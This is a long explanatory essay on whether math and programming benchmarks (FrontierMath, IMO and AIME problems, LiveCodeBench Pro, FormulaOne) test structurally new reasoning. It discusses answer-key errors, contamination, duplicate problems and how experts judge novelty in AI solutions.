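*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a secret set of hundreds of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a computer could check. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, chosen so that someone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing right. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguities and shortcuts. None of the six leading models tested in 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems.

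None of these rules requires a new method. A complicated answer prevents lucky guesses, but a model could still run a program on small cases, spot a pattern and calculate the large answer without proving that the pattern holds. Reviewers looked for such shortcuts but could hardly anticipate all of them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, called some of the hardest problems extremely challenging, but thought that a graduate student in a related field might solve them with the help of AI and algebra software. This suggests that skillfully combining existing methods would be enough.

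People have solved some of the problems quickly, too. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts had four and a half hours and internet access to try 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined. The problems the teams solved in that time probably did not require a method new to mathematics.

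OpenAI paid for the production of 300 questions, owns them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 withheld solutions. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained models on the problems, but we can be less sure that the unpublished problems were new to its models than to a competitor's.

Errors turned out to be a larger problem. Second reviews of a random sample in 2024 found mistakes in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI released a revised version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, in June after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which left 338. Chandra and colleagues also marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. A problem that every model fails may therefore have a wrong answer key rather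 than require a new idea.

According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best FrontierMath score has since risen from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Part of the rise may come from the corrections. If the first figure is from the old version and a third of its problems were impossible to get right, the models were already solving about 60% of the sound ones. Even so, a rise from 60% to 94% in nine months is large.

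Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having novel insights. But by October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Success on questions that cannot be looked up does not logically imply success on unsolved ones, but AI went from one to the other much sooner than Todd had thought likely.

### When the answer becomes available

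A question that can't be looked up when it is written can become searchable later. The solution to one TheoPhysEval problem appeared in print after the experiments had finished, and Chandra and colleagues expect more to appear, even though they asked contributors not to publish solutions in the near future. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked before the test.

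Without web access, an agent can't find a newly published answer during the test, but it also can't look up methods, as researchers routinely do. For the benchmark of unsolved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave agents no network connection but let them consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The agents could therefore read about established techniques without finding a solution published in 2026.

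Later models can still learn the solutions in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. The list of usable problems shrinks as people and machines solve them.

A question can also seem impossible to look up because people searched badly. A mathematical problem counts as open when the people who track it know of no solution, but a little-known paper may contain one, or most of one. When Epoch AI released a pilot set of unsolved problems in January 2026, its *FrontierMath* announcement listed this possibility among the reasons to discount a future solution. Epoch AI considered the risk small for well-known problems, which many people have studied.

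Adamczewski and Bloom describe how much the effort already spent on an open problem matters. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Three others, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

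### Problems that nobody has solved

If mathematicians have tried hard to solve a problem and failed, a model almost certainly can't copy the complete solution from its training data, so open problems are the most demanding kind of search-resistant question. They are awkward to use in a test, though, because they have no answer key.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, from Epoch AI, consists of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called M₂₃. A computer can check a proposed polynomial quickly, but no known technique can find one. The pilot had 14 problems, and Epoch AI later expanded the set to 50. Problems are removed once solved, because later systems could look up the solutions. Between 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution of the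 required form, so a model's failure on any one problem is hard to interpret.

Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model can settle each one by proving or disproving it. Given one attempt and $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. Four other models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

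A failure on this benchmark does not prove that a conjecture needs new mathematics. A model may have the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument uses. Astra settled two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so a single failure can also be bad luck.

### What a solution shows about its method

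Even solving an open problem may not require structural novelty. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Two of Astra's results illustrate how hard it is to judge whether a solution is structurally new.

The first concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. In 1931 Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In these examples, the fractions are 8/16 and 7/16. Mathematicians had found sets with a fraction of about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero. It used standard undergraduate linear algebra to construct matrices with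 determinants that approach zero, then built the sets from them. Bloom found the proof more natural after restating it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points.

The second result is about colouring the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if two were enough for every finite part after removing a few connections. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of connections that must be removed grows slowly enough with the size of the part. Its elementary argument removes a few connections at a time until two colours are enough, then restores them while controlling where the third colour goes.

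Neither proof was available to copy, and both rely at least partly on familiar tools. These facts don't settle whether their main ideas are new, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs. One problem can also have several solutions, so the novelty of the method has to be judged separately for each. Astra disproved the colouring conjecture in all six of its attempts, and on a first look the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments.

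Mathematicians' overall assessments of AI changed during 2026. In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models asked to prove something in algebraic geometry mostly looked for a very similar result and added one or two steps. By summer, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture using deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory that specialists in combinatorics did not normally use. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom describes this kind of achievement as filling gaps within what mathematicians collectively know. It resembles connecting the tumour problem to the fortress story, except that no one had made the connection before. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page still described even the most impressive AI results as applications of known techniques.

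That description predates OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and its large October release of proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to the "clever new ideas" in 372 papers from the October release. But he also writes that the relevant mathematicians have yet to understand them, so his phrase is more an expectation than an assessment of each method.

Bloom's own test is whether a method solves other problems and changes how people understand a field, or is a collection of tricks that works only once. He warns that this may not be clear for years or decades. Even then, mathematicians may disagree because, in Litt's view, applying a known technique and inventing one lie on a continuum. Litt suggests that a new technique may be a hundred existing things put together.

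## Recurring problem structures in olympiad mathematics

Open problems are scarce and hard to mark, but mathematics contests supply new problems with checked answers every year. Evaluators can give a model these problems as soon as a contest ends, before any developer has trained on them. The best-known contest for school students is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six problems a year and requires a proof for each. Newly worded contest problems may still have familiar structures.

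### How committees choose problems

Countries in the IMO submit unpublished problems. A committee in the host country reduces them to a shortlist of about thirty, and the team leaders vote on the final six. People check for known problems at every stage, because a contestant who had seen one in training could write out the solution from memory. Greg Burnham, who previewed the 2025 contest for Epoch AI (2025), writes that organisers also try to find every way of solving a problem, partly to rule out unintended shortcuts. Their guide to one 2024 problem contains seven solutions.

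A committee can reject a known problem only if somebody recognises it. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) points out that shortlist candidates sometimes resemble problems in books or online, and that the resemblance is hard to spot when the notation or language differs. People in Gentner and colleagues' experiments recalled old stories mainly by their characters, so committees may notice familiar wording more readily than familiar structure. Committees want problems that no contestant has seen but, like FrontierMath's reviewers, they don't insist on a new method.

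### Why ideas recur

The IMO's syllabus hardly changes. Problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and contestants don't need calculus. Students learn standard techniques by training on past papers, and some later write problems themselves.

A problem from the 1988 IMO illustrates how a technique becomes standard. If *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², the contestant must prove that the quotient *k* is a perfect square. Suppose *a* is at least as large as *b*. With *b* and *k* fixed, *a* is a root of

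x² − kbx + b² − k = 0

The other root, *kb* − *a*, is also a whole number and is smaller than *b*. Replacing *a* with it gives a smaller pair with the same quotient. Repeating this eventually makes one number 0, and then *k* is the square of the other. For 8 and 2, the quotient is 68/17 = 4, the other root is 4 × 2 − 8 = 0, and 4 is 2².

Only 11 contestants got full marks on Problem 6 of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, which can be solved with a trick known as Vieta jumping. Students now learn this trick from training books, so a new problem that needs it would have a familiar structure for them.

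In *PRIMES STEP Experience* (Gerovitch and Khovanova, 2026), Tanya Khovanova, a mathematician at MIT and former IMO gold medallist, recalls that before the internet people reused problem ideas across different countries' contests. She thinks this kept the share of interesting problems high. Now a solution appears online within an hour, so nobody can reuse the problem, and she believes this has made it difficult to design problems with elegant new ideas.

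Ending the borrowing of problems ensures that contestants get new text, but if Khovanova is right, it also leaves writers short of new ideas. Her claim is one experienced person's impression and isn't based on a count of problems.

### The AIME 2025 matches

The AIME, the American contest whose problems Golikov and colleagues scrambled, has two 15-problem exams a year. Within days of the first exam in February 2025, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched for similar problems with Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web. He reported that a problem identical to Problem 1 was on Quora.

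| | Quora | AIME 2025, Problem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In what bases *b* does *b* + 7 divide 9*b* + 7? | What is the sum of all bases *b* > 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97? |
| Translation | Not needed | 17 means *b* + 7, and 97 means 9*b* + 7 |
| Main step | 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, so *b* + 7 must divide 56 | The same |
| Possible bases | 7, 21 and 49 | 21 and 49 |
| Answer | The three bases | 21 + 49 = 70 |

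Unlike the Quora problem, the AIME problem includes a translation step and excludes base 7, which has no digit 7 or 9, so adding up all the Quora bases gives the wrong answer, 77. But the same step solves both problems, so the AIME problem has very little structural novelty relative to the Quora page.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used Deep Research to look for similar problems online for all 30 AIME problems and 30 from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. They found them for eight of the AIME problems, including some that Papailiopoulos had reported, and for one HMMT problem.

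Some matches are looser than the Quora one. In one AIME problem, an isosceles trapezoid of area 72 is drawn around a circle of radius 3. Its height is 6, so its parallel sides add up to 24. The trapezoid on the matching web page has an area of 510 and a circle of radius 10, so its height is 20 and its parallel sides add up to 51. The first steps are the same, but the AIME problem then requires the sum of the squares of the parallel sides, which also takes Pythagoras' theorem.

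The same method works on a problem in each of the year's two papers. Problem 2 of the second paper is to find when *n* + 2 divides 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9). Substituting −2 for *n* gives 39, so *n* + 2 must divide 39. In Problem 1 of the first paper, substituting −7 for *b* gives −56, so *b* + 7 must divide 56.

Balunovic and colleagues concluded that most of the matches were for easier problems and did not affect the overall results. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. OpenAI's o3-mini, released a week before the first exam paper, averaged 86.7%, or 26 of 30 problems. Even if it had recalled all eight matched problems, it would still have solved 18 of the other 22.

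Still, eight is probably an undercount. Wen and colleagues tested how well embedding searches find equivalent problems with different wording. In one example, a question about the divisors of *n* becomes a story about a theatre manager arranging *n* seats in rows. The best method put a lightly reworded problem among its top ten results 97% of the time, but a heavily disguised one only 54% of the time. Deep Research works differently, but it also has to recognise disguised problems. Balunovic and colleagues write that new contests, unlike edited problems, require "new high-level reasoning strategies", but their own matches show that this is not true of every problem.

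### What contest problems demand

Burnham also went through the first AIME 2025 paper problem by problem and found that most items needed one or two fairly standard ideas and a lot of care. In one, the task is to count the integer pairs (*x*, *y*), with both from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). One factor gives 67 pairs and the other 51, but (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The models got this right, but some students forgot to subtract the duplicate.

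The models often relied on calculation when a person would look for an insight. In a geometry problem, a person can notice that pieces of two shapes have equal areas, but the models assigned coordinates and worked through the algebra. Harder items mostly needed longer calculations, and only the hardest needed ideas that were difficult to spot.

In his IMO preview, Burnham argues that hard olympiad problems add demands for abstraction, creativity, and depth. He uses "abstraction" to mean deriving general truths about the subject instead of working through formulas, "creativity" to mean finding something new instead of applying background knowledge, and "depth" to mean the number of steps. Creativity in this sense is closest to structural novelty, but abstraction and depth also make a problem difficult.

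A correct proof doesn't show that the solver met these demands. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved one of the hardest IMO problems by repeatedly applying the given property in a long case-by-case argument. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide resembles this argument. AlphaProof failed both combinatorics problems, which Burnham thought could not be solved by this kind of repetitive argument.

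### The 2025 forecast and result

Before the 2025 IMO, Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal. He gave only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest of each day. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI then each solved the same five problems, including Problem 3, and won gold.

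In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argues that the medals nevertheless showed little that was new. He relies partly on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Chen's rating | Burnham's description | Google's and OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Easy after one insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Long geometrical grind | Solved |
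| 3 | 25 | The obvious approach works | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward analysis of cases | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious approach works | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | Not solved |

The five solved problems were all rated 25 or lower for difficulty. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated that low. AI had already solved harder ones, as AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in 2024 and a Google model solved one rated 30 in May. Problem 6 was harder than any problem AI had solved before.

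Problem 3 is about functions for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. Setting *a* and *b* both to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*ⁿ. Trying prime numbers next gives most of the proof that *f*(*n*) is never more than 4*n*. The models took essentially the same approach as people do.

Burnham was explaining away an outcome he had given a 5% chance, but the difficulty ratings were not his own, and the solutions support him on Problem 3. However, ratings based on human difficulty poorly predict how hard a problem is for models. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, yet none of the public models that Balunovic and colleagues had tested by then solved it. People can see that one of the lines in the problem must run along the edge of a triangle, which reduces every larger case to a small one. Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs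 of algebra to prove this. Burnham credits them with reliability because they had a single submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

### The opposing case and the perfect scores of 2026

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that IMO problems demand a new level of sustained creative thinking compared with earlier benchmarks. OpenAI's model had the same time limits as contestants and no tools or internet access. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose training, and the model responded that it could not solve Problem 6.

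This makes it less likely that OpenAI had tuned the model to olympiad patterns, although a general-purpose model has presumably read thousands of olympiad solutions. Better support for Wei's view came from First Proof, a February 2026 challenge with ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Systems that could only repeat contest patterns would be very unlikely to do that. But these were later results on other questions, so they don't contradict Burnham's reading of the five IMO problems.

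By July 2026, AI models could solve even the hardest IMO problems. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO, compared with 35 for Google and OpenAI in 2025. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the organisers assessed the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das reported that four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored 42.

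According to 钟's *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (2026), Huawei's entry was an agent built for contests, not a general model, and could use outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing. The problems were also within reach of several members of a strong team. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists full marks on Problem 3 for two of the six US contestants and on Problem 6 for four. The perfect scores show that AI can now solve a whole IMO paper, but to find out whether any solution needed a new idea, someone would have to go through the proofs, as Burnham did in 2025.

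### Less familiar contests

If models depend on patterns from famous contests, they should do worse on problems from obscure ones. In *EEFSUVA*, Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025) tested two models on about 39 problems, mostly from contests in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. All the problems had numerical answers, and none were in geometry. A problem counted as failed only if the model got it wrong twice. The table compares the results with the scores Balunovic and colleagues reported for models on BRUMO, a contest run at Brown University, and on the 2025 IMO.

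| Model | BRUMO 2025 | IMO 2025 | EEFSUVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 31.6% | 0% |

The gap between scores on BRUMO and EEFSUVA is large, but EEFSUVA's problems may be harder. GPT-5 did almost as well on them as on the IMO, though this comparison is rough because IMO graders mark proofs and give partial credit. EEFSUVA also has so few problems that GPT-5's true success rate on it could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%.

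It is also unclear how unfamiliar the problems were. Khatibi and colleagues chose them partly because models were less likely to have seen them, but later argue that they were almost certainly in the training data, since they are at least five years old and available online. If so, the low scores aren't evidence of how models perform on unseen structures.

Khatibi and colleagues' best evidence that models rely on old patterns is a transcript in which Gemini, working on a game with boxes of coins, cited a formula as "the value from the official IMO Shortlist". They think Gemini had recalled a similar problem and reused its answer. But they don't identify that problem, and Gemini may have made up the reference.

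Results on Wen and colleagues' much larger collection suggest otherwise. GPT-5 scored 69.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.4% on 6,400 problems from the official booklets of many countries. These figures are not directly comparable with EEFSUVA's, because many national problems are easier than the IMO's and GPT-5 graded the answers. But they make it doubtful that GPT-5 fails most problems from outside the famous Western contests.

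### What would show that a contest problem is structurally new

Judging whether an olympiad problem is structurally new requires comparing its solutions, not just its wording, with those of earlier problems at a stated level of description. In Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. The answer is 2,112, far below the obvious guess of 4,048. One known proof uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem of 1935, which implies that any ordering of 2,025 different numbers contains an increasing sequence and a decreasing one whose lengths add up to at least 90. The theorem is familiar, but few people would think of applying it to the uncovered squares. Any structural novelty in the problem comes from that connection and the construction around it.

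The comparison also has to cover every known solution, because a single familiar route makes the problem routine for someone who knows it. For a model, that includes routes no contestant would know. Burnham's example is a problem from the 2025 US olympiad related to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic in geometry. He doubts the organisers expected any contestant to make this connection, but language models did. They still did not solve the problem, but in another case an obscure article might contain the whole trick.

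When experts suspect that an older problem has the same structure as a new one, they can test whether seeing its solution helps. Wen and colleagues tried this with 35 olympiad problems. Experts paired each with an earlier or later problem that shared an idea. In one pair, the Chinese problem is to prove that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers never equals a product of 4,028 consecutive whole numbers, and the Russian problem is to prove the same for a billion and two million. Human graders scored seven models, whose average rose from 62% without help to 67% when they were given the solved problem that experts had chosen. The average was also 67% with a solved problem chosen by an embedding search.

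The gains may have been small because the models already knew the techniques, so they don't show that the pairs had little in common. The test would be more informative with students, or with small models whose entire training data the researchers know. If the older solution helped such solvers much more than an equally long solution to an unrelated problem, the newer problem would not be structurally new. If none of the candidate older solutions helped, the case for novelty would be stronger, though somebody might still find a closer match in another country's old olympiad papers.

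## Recurring problem structures in competitive programming

Programming contests also reuse ideas, but a computer can mark the solutions because they are programs. A contest problem gives a task, the maximum input size, and a time limit, often a few seconds. The judging system runs each submission on hidden test cases and accepts it only if every output is correct and the program stays within the time and memory limits.

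The size of the input can determine which method works. In a problem from the site AtCoder, the program has to find the fewest digits to change in a long string of 0s and 1s so that it contains a given shorter string. The obvious method is to try the short string at every position and count the mismatches. With strings of 1,000 and 500 digits, this takes about 250,000 comparisons, which a computer does almost instantly. With a million and 500,000 digits, it takes about 250 billion, far too many for the 3-second limit. The solver then needs the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique that can count the mismatches at all positions at once. Changing only the size limit can therefore be a structure-changing edit.

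### One search routine, two stories

One task might give a list of direct flights and ask for the fewest flights needed to get from Oslo to Lima. Another might give a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and ask for the fewest steps needed to leave 4 litres in a jug. A step means filling a jug, emptying a jug, or pouring one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

Both reduce to breadth-first search, a standard way to find a shortest path when every step counts the same. The program lists everything it can reach in one step, then everything new it can reach in two, and so on until the target appears. For the flights, it lists cities. For the jugs, it lists pairs of amounts, with the 3-litre jug first:

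| Steps | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 0), (0, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 3), (3, 5), (3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3), (0, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 5), (2, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 0), (2, 5) |
| 6 | (0, 1), (3, 4) |

The answer is six steps. A contestant with a program for the flights only has to rewrite the part that lists the next moves. The hard part is noticing that pairs of amounts can be treated as cities, because the jug problem doesn't mention a map. Problems can share a structure but have different stories, which helps explain how Spiesberger and colleagues could find semantic duplicates for as many as 76% of their Codeforces problems, mostly with different problem statements.

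### Knowledge, logic and observation

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) contains 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC, a contest for university teams, each captured during its contest, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by what a contestant mainly needs to solve it.

| Label | What makes the problem easy | Example |
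|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing a technique or having the code ready | Counting mismatches between two long strings |
| Logic | Working systematically through a derivation | Counting the ways to split numbers into groups so that the gaps between each group's largest and smallest add up to no more than a limit |
| Observation | Spotting one short insight | Predicting the winner of a colouring game |

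The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Models generally did well on topics that depend on knowledge or logic. On most topics that depend on observation, such as game theory and greedy algorithms (which take the best-looking option at each step), most models had Codeforces ratings below 1500. For comparison, o4-mini-high's overall rating was 2116.

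Zheng and colleagues argue that this is because the code for knowledge problems appears word for word in the training data, while observation problems need insights that a model cannot retrieve. But they did not search any training data, and their labels describe what a human contestant needs, which is only a rough guide to what is familiar to a model.

Their own example of an observation problem illustrates the difficulty. Alice and Bob take turns painting two adjacent cells white in a row of red and blue cells. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and whoever cannot move loses. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. Otherwise the result depends on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate, and the solver has to notice that the values of these stretches eventually repeat every 34 cells. This part is a known game, Dawson's Kayles, whose repetition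 mathematicians found in the 1950s. Someone who recognises the game needs much less insight, and a language model may well have read about it.

The labels also mix novelty with other demands. Problems with many separate cases count as observation problems, but models often failed them by overlooking an unusual case, which can also happen when the method is familiar. The table of topics lists binary search, a textbook technique, under observation, while the discussion of the results treats it as logic.

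The mix of difficulties may have exaggerated the gap as well. In the usual rating formula, a solver with rating R solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400))

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems rated 1500 and 20% of those rated 2500. The formula gives it a rating of about 1740 on the first group and 2260 on the second, so it looks stronger on topics with harder problems. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level only on combinatorics, segment trees (a data structure) and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems. These three had the highest average difficulty of the 19 topics. This effect can't fully explain the differences between topics, however, because interactive problems, in which the program sends queries to the judge, had an average difficulty of 2152, but o4-mini-high's rating on them was only about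 1500.

### Results since June 2025

Three months after LiveCodeBench Pro appeared, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system therefore solved any observation problems in the set, despite models' earlier weakness on them, but twelve problems are too few to compare success rates by category.

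*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) compared how models performed on seven topics, using 45 older Codeforces problems for each, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 29 of the greedy problems and 27 to 31 on each other topic. The older GPT-4o solved 13 greedy problems and 15 to 19 on each other topic, a difference that could be due to chance.

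Sonnet's even results are weak evidence that the gap has narrowed. The problems were old enough to be in both models' training data. Jha and Jha also ran each program on at most three public test cases, so some wrong programs probably passed. Their topics do not match the three labels in LiveCodeBench Pro.

### How problem setters judge novelty

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight expert problem setters for *AutoCode*, and all eight said they often start from an existing problem and add, remove or change conditions. Zhou and colleagues had language models do the same with Codeforces problems. Top competitive programmers graded the resulting problems on a scale in which each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

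| Level | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A program can solve the problem within the limits |
| 2 | The supplied solution has the right basic idea |
| 3 | Quality of at least 3 out of 5 |
| 4 | Quality of at least 4 out of 5 |
| 5 | Novelty |
| 6 | Quality of 5 out of 5 |

Graders rate a problem as novel if, as far as even experienced setters know, it has not appeared in earlier contests or archives, and as not novel if it closely resembles an existing problem. They can also answer "unknown". The rating therefore depends on what the graders remember, and people often fail to recall a problem that has the same structure but a different story. Archive searches help only partly because they also miss many heavily disguised matches, as Wen and colleagues found with mathematics problems.

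Of the problems that passed automatic checks for faults, 23% had novel or creative designs, but the share that graders called novel may have been much higher. On average, novel problems were 498 rating points harder than the originals, other problems were 108 points harder, and all problems together were 334 points harder. If these averages cover the same set, about 58% of the problems were novel, since 0.58 × 498 + 0.42 × 108 ≈ 334. The 23% may then be the share that reached level 5, which also requires high quality. The scale can't show how many dull problems are new, because a novel problem with a quality of 3 stays at level 3.

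One generated problem that reached the standard of the ICPC or IOI uses a grid of 0s and 1s. The task is to choose a rectangle of a given size and find the fewest flips of whole rows or columns within it that make its border, apart from the corners, all 1s and its interior all 0s. Each flip changes either none or two of the cells in any 2 × 2 block, so it never changes whether the block has an odd or even number of 1s. A program can therefore use this parity to rule out impossible rectangles, with running totals to check each one quickly. Parity checks and running totals are both standard techniques, and the target pattern comes from an older Codeforces problem about portals in the game Minecraft.

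Zhou and colleagues found that the models mostly combined known techniques and rarely produced problems that needed a new way of reasoning. So a problem can count as novel on their scale even if every part of its solution is familiar, like the database queries that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' network could assemble from known pieces.

Language models were poor substitutes for the expert graders. The correlation between o3's ratings and the experts' was 0.11 for novelty and 0.07 for quality. The experts agreed well with one another on quality, with a correlation of 0.71, but Zhou and colleagues report no such figure for novelty, so disagreement among the experts could explain some of the mismatch there. Language models may still be better at finding duplicates, because Spiesberger and colleagues' judge was given both problems, whereas a model rating the novelty of a single problem has to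 recall any earlier version.

### One theorem and 120 hard problems

In some benchmarks the problems share a method by design. *FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 problems about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Each problem states a condition, and the program must add up the weights of all the sets of points that meet it. The conditions can all be expressed in one formal language, monadic second-order logic. A 1990 theorem by Bruno Courcelle guarantees that an efficient program exists for every such condition, provided the graph is enough like a tree.

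The programs all move a small window across the graph and record only what they will need later. Suppose every point outside the chosen set must be next to a point in it. For each point in the window, the program records whether it is in the set, next to a point already in the set, or neither. If a point leaves the window in the last state, the program discards that partial solution because it has already processed all the point's neighbours. With three points in a row, the valid sets are the middle point alone, any two points, and all three. If each point has a weight of 1, the total weight of these sets is 1 + 6 + 3 = 10.

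The recipe doesn't specify what to record, and this can be hard to work out. One condition forbids chains of four points in which only consecutive points are joined. The window may contain only two of the four, so the program must also record how the points in the window connect to chosen points that have left it. Another problem forbids both these chains and all cycles of odd length. A short proof shows that, without the chains, ruling out triangles is enough to rule out every odd cycle. Every triangle is entirely inside the window at some stage, so the program can check for triangles there without keeping more records.

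Software can apply the recipe automatically in simpler cases. *Practical Access to Dynamic Programming on Tree Decompositions* (2018) describes a tool that does this for a small part of the logic, which is enough to express problems such as colouring a graph with three colours.

Beniamini and colleagues gave the models a description of the method, three solved examples, and software that moved the window, so the models only had to write five short functions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had ten attempts at each problem and solved 1 of the 120. With a single attempt, o3-Pro also solved 1 and Grok 4 Heavy solved none. All four models did much better on 100 easier problems from the same family, so they could use the method when the records were simple.

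Random slips in long solutions are unlikely to explain such low scores. One problem that Beniamini and colleagues work through takes 15 connected steps. If a model got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve the problem in 21% of attempts, and would have about a 90% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The models more likely kept making the same kinds of mistake. For instance, some knew the general method but not what information to keep, and discarded a set because its parts were not yet connected, although a later point could have joined them.

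AAI, the company behind the benchmark, also sorts all 220 problems, including the 100 easier ones, into three tiers. According to its undated leaderboard page, *FormulaOne*, no model could solve any of the 20 problems in the hardest tier. Beniamini and colleagues tested models from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the 2025 models' scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

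## Grading novelty by what the system already knows

A FormulaOne problem is only partly new to a model that already has the general method. A yes-or-no label would hide this, so some researchers grade novelty on a scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how much a system must add to what it already has.

### Priors, experience and the developer

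Chollet divides what a system already has into priors and experience. Priors are the knowledge and abilities it starts with, such as rules a programmer wrote, and experience is the material it then learns from. With enough of either, a developer can make a system good at almost any fixed task. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests Chollet designed, calls this "buying" skill and argues that it masks how well the system itself generalises.

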